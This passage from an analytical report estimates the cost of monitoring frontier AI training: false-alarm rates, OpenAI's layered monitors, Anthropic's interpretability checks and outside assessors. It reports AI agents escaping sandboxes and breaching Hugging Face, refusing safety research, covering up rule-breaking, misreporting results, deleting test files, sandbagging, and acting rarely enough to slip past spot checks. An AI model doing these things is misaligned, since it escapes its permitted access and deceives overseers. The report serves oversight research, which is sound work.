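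Real reviewers would probably do worse than the table suggests. The 84.7% figure is for single steps, and a reviewer judging a whole trace has to judge many. Physicians may also share misconceptions, which would make a third opinion less useful. The physicians in *DDX-TRACE* agreed much less on whether a step was essential, which is closer to what a reviewer has to decide when a model has used a true but irrelevant fact.

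Fatigue is harder to measure. Psychologists have found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as a session goes on, often within the first half hour. In visual search experiments, people also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reading traces is slower and more varied than watching a screen, so the effect may be smaller. Still, reviewers who find one real problem in every twelve flags have good reason to expect the next flag to be false. When four flags in five are real, reviewers may instead accept a flag as real without reading the trace closely.

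A developer can measure both tendencies by mixing cases with known answers into the queue, much as Lightman and colleagues used quality-control questions for their labellers. Reviewing fifty such cases takes 25 hours at 30 minutes each. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50 planted problems, their true detection rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious decline but not a small one.

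### Sampling what the machines let through

To find out how many problems the automated reader missed, the developer has to review unflagged episodes. In the example, there are 989,110 of these, with 100 problems among them. A reviewer who read 300 at random would spend 150 hours and almost certainly find nothing. As with the tests for false alarms, finding no problems in a sample of 300 only rules out rates above about 1%. The automated reader could still have missed up to about 9,900 problems, eleven times as many as it caught.

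The flags that the second stage rejected are a much better place to look. Of these 9,880 flags, 90 are real, so problems are about 90 times as common there as among the unflagged episodes. Reading 300 of them also takes 150 hours, but it would turn up two or three problems on average, and reviewers could study those cases to learn why the second stage went wrong.

A developer can have another machine read the sample of unflagged episodes. OpenAI does this with a random 5% of the activity that its probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news account, the company takes this sample because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

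Suppose probes did the first screening in the example, with the same 90% and 1%. A 5% sample of the unflagged episodes would contain about 49,500 episodes and five of the 100 missed problems. People would need 24,700 hours to read it. An automated reader followed by a second stage, with the same rates as before, would reduce it to about 14 cases, or seven hours of human work. Four of the 14 would be real:

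> estimated missed problems = real cases found ÷ (share sampled × share caught by the reader × share kept by the second stage)

With four real cases, this gives 4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 99. Because the count is so small, chance could easily have produced one real case or eight, and the estimate would then have been about 25 or 200.

The estimate is also too low if the automated reader misses the same kinds of cases as the probes. OpenAI's sample tests only the probes, so a developer who wanted to know what the model-based reviewer misses would have to sample the episodes it passes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the company's ways of evaluating its monitors, along with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the system.

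### About 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of trajectories

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's work on a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

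Fewer than one trajectory in 10,000 led to these alerts. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, about two thirds of one person's working time over five months. If the monitor had sent people false alarms for 1% of 20 million trajectories, reviewers would have had 200,000 to check, which would take 56 person-years.

The low count of 1,000 alerts shows that a developer can limit human review even when the monitor covers almost everything. It is weaker evidence that misbehaviour is rare, because the number of alerts also depends on the company's threshold. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so the number of real problems is lower. The monitor also caught every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can easily miss subtle faults in an agent's reasoning.

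### Four layers before a person

By October, OpenAI had expanded this monitoring into the layered system it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and all internal traffic from the coding tool Codex. Where OpenAI uses the probes, they run before the model-based reviewer, which examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.

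Anything this reviewer flags goes to an investigative agent, which does work that would otherwise take up much of a person's 30 minutes. NDTV Profit says it can look up the purpose of an evaluation, read available transcripts of earlier work by the agent under review, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code to examine the evidence. Knowing the purpose helps to remove false alarms, since an attack on a server may be part of a security exercise. Separate investigators look for security incidents that may need immediate action and for behaviour that merits further research.

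For sensitive work, another automated layer compares the transcript with network logs, system records and earlier incidents before alerting anyone. High-priority security alerts then typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the agent's work automatically. In September, a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. OpenAI afterwards paused its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen containment, so a confirmed alert can disrupt development far more than the review itself does.

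OpenAI also replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This result is less convincing than the September alert because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it strengthened the system.

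These response times would be hard to match in a check of medical reasoning, because a physician has to judge whether the model had a good reason for a diagnosis, whereas network logs can show whether a model reached the internet. Medical cases are also less urgent. If a run of one million episodes lasted 30 days, the 1,010 flags from the example would arrive at about 34 a day and take 17 hours a day to review, enough work for two or three people. The 10,890 flags from the automated reader alone would need about 23 people working eight hours every day.

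Training continues while people review flagged cases. When an episode triggers OpenAI's monitors, the company keeps it in training with its reward unchanged, so that the model has no incentive to hide its misconduct. A reviewer who confirms a shortcut therefore doesn't prevent the model from learning from that episode, but the finding can help the company decide whether to change the task or the scoring rule, or to pause the run. According to OpenAI's account of its safety process, its Safety Advisory Group may also review decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient.

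Comparing flag counts across checkpoints can mislead decision-makers if the tasks have changed. To compare models, OpenAI has each one continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point. A developer could similarly give each checkpoint the same prompts and have people review a sample of the resulting flags.

OpenAI monitors some external use of its most capable models but does not routinely send flagged cases to its own reviewers. Where the system supports it, OpenAI can pause the conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Customers then supply much of the review time.

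### Reading summaries at Anthropic

Automated summaries and ratings saved Anthropic's researchers a great deal of reading when they reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's training. Reading 300,000 full transcripts at 30 minutes each would take 150,000 hours, or about 83 person-years. A 100-word summary takes about 25 seconds to read, so reading 300,000 summaries would take about 2,100 hours, and reading only the 1% rated most worrying would take about 21 hours.

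A behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of episodes would appear in about 30 of the 300,000 transcripts. Researchers could find it in an afternoon if the summaries mentioned it and the ratings placed those transcripts near the top. If the summariser relied on the model's explanation and left the behaviour out, researchers would have no reason to open those transcripts.

### The missing numbers

Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no numerical detection rates. OpenAI says monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol. News accounts of the system don't give a false-alarm rate, the number of reviewers or total staff hours. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in an earlier version of the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

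Indirect evidence suggests that false alarms are a burden. According to Diario TI, they prevent OpenAI from keeping urgent alerts active around the clock for all activity. Only alerts from the most advanced training can wake someone at night. Alerts for most other work reach staff during office hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause the flagged activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the harm from a slow response, but every false alarm that nobody dismissed in time would interrupt legitimate work.

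Without these figures, another developer can't estimate how many reviewers it would need. In the example, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% cuts the flags from 10,890 to about 1,900 and the review time from 5,445 hours to 950, without missing any more problems. If each flag took as long to review as a fully verified log in *TRAIL*, the 1,900 flags would take about 3,600 hours.

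## Which checks fit a frontier training run

A developer can run some explanation-based checks on every training episode, others on a fixed set of test prompts at each checkpoint, and the rest only on a small sample. The choice for each check depends on how the computing and human time it needs grow with the size of the model and the run, and on how much of the work people have to do.

### How costs grow

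The table shows how the work per case changes when the model has twice as many parameters or the trace is twice as long. We assume that larger models grow in depth and width together, so twice the parameters means about 26% more layers and 26% more activations per layer. The table leaves out the extra compute for attention.

| Check | Twice the parameters | Twice the trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on every token | ×1.26 | ×2 |
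| Automated reader of a fixed size | No change | ×2, or ×4 if it rereads everything after each step |
| KernelSHAP, fixed number of coalitions | ×2 | ×2 |
| Gradient times input, one output token | ×2 | ×2 |
| Gradient times input, every output token | ×2 | ×4 |
| Exact patching of every active feature | ×2.5 | ×4 |
| Expert step labels | No change | ×2 or more |

Doubling a model's parameters doubles the compute needed to train it on the same number of tokens. A linear probe therefore takes a smaller share of training compute, gradient methods take the same share, and exact patching takes a share about a quarter larger. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes 2.5 times as much compute when the model doubles in size, so its share also grows by a quarter. Analyst time is harder to project because the published estimates come mostly from one research group and a few models.

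Checks that use test prompts take more work as the number of checkpoints grows. Testing 1,000 prompts at each of 50 checkpoints gives 50,000 cases. Computing attribution graphs for all of them would take about 0.2% of the invented model's training compute. Reading the graphs at two hours each would take 100,000 hours, or 56 person-years.

The work of checking training episodes depends on how many there are. Ten times as many episodes take ten times as much compute to generate and ten times as much for an automated reader to check, so the reader's compute remains the same fraction of the compute used to generate them. Human review time also grows tenfold. If the reader sends one episode in 1,000 to people and each takes ten minutes to review, going from 5.3 million episodes to 53 million raises the human work from half a person-year to about five. To manage with the same number of reviewers,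 the developer would have to send them only one episode in 10,000.

### Continuous checks, checkpoint checks and spot checks

The next table assumes that a developer will spend up to about 1% of training compute, or a few person-years, on each check. The cost column covers the following amounts of work:

- **Continuous:** all 5.3 million training episodes, at 32,768 tokens each.
- **Once per checkpoint:** 1,000 cases at each of 50 checkpoints. Rollouts and activation descriptions use traces of 10,000 tokens, and the other checks use prompts of 1,000.
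- **Spot check:** 50 cases in total.

| Check | Place | Deciding term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Continuous | Machine cost per case | Less than a billionth of training compute |
| Dictionary of one million features | Continuous | Machine cost per case | 0.02% |
| Automated reader, 20 billion parameters | Continuous | Machine cost per case | 0.03% |
| Process reward model, 200 billion parameters | Continuous | Fixed cost of the step labels | 0.3%, plus the labels |
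| Human review of one episode in 1,000, at ten minutes each | Continuous | Share sent to people | Half a person-year |
| Gradient scores compared with expert highlights | Once per checkpoint | Fixed cost of the highlights | 260 hours, paid once |
| KernelSHAP | Once per checkpoint | Machine cost per case | 0.17% |
| Rollouts from every step | Once per checkpoint | Machine cost per case | 0.3% |
| Activation-to-text description of every token | Once per checkpoint | Machine cost per case | 0.04% |
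| Attribution graphs that a language model sorts | Once per checkpoint | Machine cost per case | 0.2%, plus the sorting |
| Exact patching of every active feature | Spot check | Machine cost per case | 0.1% |
| Attribution graphs that analysts read | Spot check | Human time per case | 100 hours |
| Expert labels on ten-step medical traces | Spot check | Human time per case | 50 hours |

Running gradient times input on every training episode would take about 0.9% of the training compute, but people would also have to highlight the questions, which is impractical at this scale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training could have used up to about 333,000 different questions, and highlighting them all at the pace of the trainees in *MedPAIR* would take about 48 person-years. With a fixed test set, experts highlight each question once and the developer reuses their highlights at every checkpoint.

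Whether attribution graphs fit a frontier training run depends on reusing a dictionary across checkpoints, since training a new cross-layer transcoder at all 50 checkpoints could take about 70% of the training compute. Anthropic had some success with reuse on Claude Opus 4.6, where a sparse autoencoder from one checkpoint had a stable reconstruction error on others. However, that dictionary covered only one layer, and a full graph needs to cover many layers.

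A developer could save money by testing only the final checkpoint, but would find problems later. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose analysts explain 50 randomly chosen answers and find sound reasoning in all of them. The model may still use a shortcut in some of its other answers. If it does so at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no example is:

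> chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e⁻³ is about 5%, so:

> 95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Fifty clean cases therefore give a bound of about 6%. A bound of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean cases. The table converts these case counts into labour at two hours per prompt. The last column uses Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that only a quarter of prompts yield a satisfying explanation.

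| Clean explanations | Upper bound on the rate | Labour if every prompt works | Labour if a quarter work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 100 hours | 400 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 600 hours | 2,400 hours (1.3 person-years) |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6,000 hours (3.3 person-years) | 24,000 hours (13.3 person-years) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 60,000 hours (33 person-years) | 240,000 hours (133 person-years) |

If a quarter of prompts yield usable explanations, analysts would have to attempt 12,000 prompts to get 3,000 explanations. A bound of 0.1% would still allow up to 5,300 faulty episodes in a run of 5.3 million, and the result would apply to only one checkpoint. Repeating the work at 50 checkpoints would take 667 person-years at that success rate, or 167 if every prompt worked.

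The rule assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the population the developer cares about. Sixteen attempts at the same question are not independent, because a shortcut that works in one attempt will probably work in others. A sample of short exam questions gives no bound for long coding tasks.

The bound also assumes that analysts recognise the faults they are shown. If they notice only half, they need twice as many cases for the same bound. Leaving out prompts that yield no explanation does no harm if they are as likely to be sound as the rest. But if a shortcut runs through the part of the model that the dictionary fails to capture, it may occur on those very prompts, and explaining more of the other prompts would not reveal it.

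One fault in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. A developer who finds one fault in 3,000 explanations can rule out only fault rates above about 0.16%.

By the same rule, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault needs a number of random completions equal to about three divided by the fault's rate. In earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour, such as planting a vulnerability in software and then reporting it as a discovery, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. A random sample would need at least 1.5 million completions to have a 95% chance of including such a case. Explaining that many completions at two hours each would take about 1,700 person-years.

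### Random cases and suspicious cases

Automated graders can read enough randomly sampled transcripts to put a useful upper bound on how often a behaviour occurs. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every transcript, and a researcher reviewed its responses for those with a sandbagging score above zero or a concerning-behaviour rating of at least 3 out of 10. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of transcripts that contain it.

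That bound covers only sandbagging that the grader could recognise, and Anthropic warns that such a test could easily miss a subtle, unspoken form. The transcripts also came from four versions of the model: two partly trained checkpoints, the final version, and one without safety training. If each had supplied 250 transcripts, the bound for any one version would be 1.2%.

In a larger test, Anthropic took 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to its coding tool and reran them with Opus 4.6. Anthropic flagged no sabotage, so the bound is about 0.03%, again for sabotage that the test could detect.

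Reviewing suspicious episodes finds more faults than reviewing the same number of random ones. In the earlier example of one million episodes, 0.1% were faulty, as were 8% of those the automated reader flagged. A person who reviewed 300 random episodes would probably find no faults, while 300 flagged episodes would contain about 24 faulty ones.

Those 25 faults give a fault rate of 8% for the reviewed episodes only. To estimate the rate across all episodes, the developer has to know how each case entered the sample. If reviewers read a random 300 of the 10,890 flagged episodes, each fault they find represents about 36 among the flagged episodes. They also need a random sample of the unflagged episodes to estimate how many faults the reader missed. If an analyst just picks the strangest transcripts, the faults can't be weighted this way.

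A model might also misbehave so rarely that a small random sample would miss it. Anthropic tested whether models could deliberately act at a low rate by asking them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. When given neither a source of randomness nor a suggested method, Claude Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 attempts. When the prompt suggested a way to make random choices, the model took the action 18 times, or 0.45% of the time. Models of that generation were therefore bad at deliberately acting at low rates without help, but a later model that could limit its misbehavior to one in 100,000 attempts would pass almost any spot check.

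### What Anthropic examined before release

Two system cards from early 2026 describe how Anthropic used internal methods. It used dictionary features, attribution graphs and an activation oracle on Claude Opus 4.6. "Activation oracle" was an earlier name for Anthropic's activation-to-text tool, which wrote 256 tokens about each activation. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on features, activation descriptions and steering, which means strengthening or weakening a concept inside the model to see how its behaviour changes.

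The table lists the main individual cases. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined the final version unless it states otherwise.

| Behaviour | Cases examined | Version | What the finding changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result | One example, with an attribution graph | Final | Pointed to two competing calculations instead of a plan to deceive |
| Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in another language | Five transcripts | Earlier versions | Showed that the model had inferred the user's language long before answering |
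| Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research | One representative prompt | Final | Supported the view that the model mistook the request for misuse |
| Opus 4.6 wrote an answer that its own working contradicted | One example, with an attribution graph | In training | Traced the answer to an error in the answer key |
| Mythos Preview emptied files it could not delete | One episode | In training | Drew attention to a task with a missing tool |
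| Mythos Preview covered up rule-breaking | Two transcripts | Earlier versions | Showed concepts of concealment active at the time |
| Mythos Preview considered its grader without writing so | Two episodes | In training | Revealed possible reasoning that was missing from the trace |

In the first case, a tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. Features for deception were active, which made the false report look deliberate. The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this result outweighed the tool's. However, the deception features became active just after the model gave the number, so it may have detected that its report was false.

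Most of these findings changed how the researchers explained a behaviour, and Anthropic links few of them to a specific change in the model. For example, refusals to help with safety research fell from about 60% in the previous generation to 14% in Opus 4.6, but Anthropic does not attribute this drop to the internal analysis. It does report that it sometimes fixed training problems that feature monitoring had revealed in Mythos Preview, though it does not say how often.

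Checks covered many more cases when nobody had to interpret each one by hand. To learn whether Mythos Preview could tell it was being tested, Anthropic had its activation-to-text tool describe the model's state at the start of each reply, and a language model graded the descriptions. In the tests, 7.6% of replies showed awareness of being tested, mostly without the model mentioning it. As a control, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work and found such awareness in seven of about 2,700 replies.

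Anthropic also compared feature activations between several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 to see which concepts had become more or less active during training. Researchers inspected only the features that had changed most. They found nothing especially worrying, though the same analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a large rise in awareness of being tested.

Anthropic does not report hours for the internal work separately. The whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took "many hundreds of hours of expert time", which included reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts. If the total was 800 hours, analysts working only on attribution graphs could have attempted 400 prompts in that time and explained about 100.

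### The labour of outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. Of the four, Apollo Research has given the clearest staffing details. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, they will work a total of 3,600 hours, or two person-years.

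The team will examine whether training rewards subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. It will also study whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Attribution graphs would be a poor use of all 3,600 of the team's hours, because they would yield about 450 usable explanations and, if all were clean, a bound of about 0.7%.

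ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting the internals of models, will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Of the four projects, this one comes closest to using internal explanations while a developer can still change the model. It is also the vaguest, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). News accounts don't give the number of researchers or the length of the work.

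The other two assessors will look mainly at behaviour and tests. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and may return for about eight weeks in early 2027.

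These are much larger efforts than the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. If all three investigators were there every day, that was 18 person-days, or about 144 hours. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

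Reviewers' access matters as much as their hours, because it determines what their samples can represent. METR will be able to sample checkpoints and training episodes from the run it studies, so it could estimate how often a fault occurs in that run. Apollo Research will receive selected models and checkpoints, so any rate it measures will apply only to those.

Assessors could find it harder to spot suspicious cases if their access to staff is limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. She argues that employees can point out what outsiders are missing. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen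 the arrangements. It also says assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

### Reassurance or hypotheses

Arithmetic and Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview both support the case against relying on spot checks. Before allowing wide internal use of the model, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen quick assessments. It found no coherent harmful goals and saw early signs of several later problems, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. Anthropic said this was because the worst behaviours were rare, its tests could not imitate very long tasks well, and the short deadline had favoured looking for blatant failures.

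An explanation of a transcript can be incomplete. In one of the two episodes about graders, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. The activation-to-text tool described reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no dictionary feature for it. They suspect that the dictionary was too small to have learned one. If they had used only the dictionary, they would have missed this sign. They did not test whether the apparent reasoning affected what the model did.

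Anthropic treats its internal investigations as supporting evidence. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company says it is "further reassured" by the limited investigations it has done on recent models, but it bases its assessment mainly on behaviour, monitoring and experience with earlier models.

Defenders of spot checks can reply that a few explained cases cannot establish that a model is safe but can suggest what to look for, and a probe or a program can then look for it everywhere. For example, during training Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48, because the answer key was wrong and training had rewarded it for 48. Once a graph has revealed this mechanism in one problem, a developer can search the other training tasks for traces that switch between two answers, then check those tasks' answer keys.

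Anthropic's researchers found a feature for panic and anxiety that was active in these traces, and estimated that it was active for genuine reasons in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes. A developer could not use the feature alone to count the faulty answer keys, because it was also active in many long traces without visible distress. The developer would still have to check a sample of the flagged episodes.

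Some of these follow-up searches need no access to the model's internals. When Anthropic tried to explain why training had made some reckless actions more common, it struggled to link the change to particular features. It had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the behaviour. OpenAI's auditing agents also use unusual cases, modifying tasks to find new failures, such as a model fabricating replacements for lost records. When a failure reveals a gap in OpenAI's tests, researchers confirm the failure and build a fixed test to run on other models.

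The hypothesis argument is stronger when analyst time is scarce. With 1,000 hours at two hours per prompt, analysts can attempt 500 prompts and explain about 125. If all 125 come from a random sample and are clean, the upper bound on the fault rate is 2.4%, which is too high to be very informative about rare faults. If the analysts instead spend 800 hours on suspicious cases, they get about 100 explanations of behaviour that already worries someone. The remaining 200 hours yield 25 random explanations and a bound of about 12%.

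Even that small random sample is useful, because an automated reader may never flag some shortcuts, such as picking the longest option. If a model used that shortcut in 20% of its answers, 25 random explanations would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one example.

The developer could then change the length of the options in 1,000 questions and test each of 50 checkpoints on them. This would show roughly when the shortcut appeared and how common it had become, and for the invented model it would take less than a millionth of the training compute.
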